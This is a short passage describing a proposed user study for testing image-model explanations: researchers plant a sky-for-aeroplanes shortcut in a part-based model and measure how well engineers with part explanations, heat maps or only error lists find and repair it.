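To test the builders' claim fairly, researchers could plant a known fault in a part model, such as relying on sky to recognise aeroplanes, and ask engineers to find and repair it. Some engineers would have the part explanations, some would have heat maps, and some would have only the model's errors. The researchers would then measure how many engineers found the fault, how long they took, and whether the repaired model did better on new images without getting worse elsewhere.
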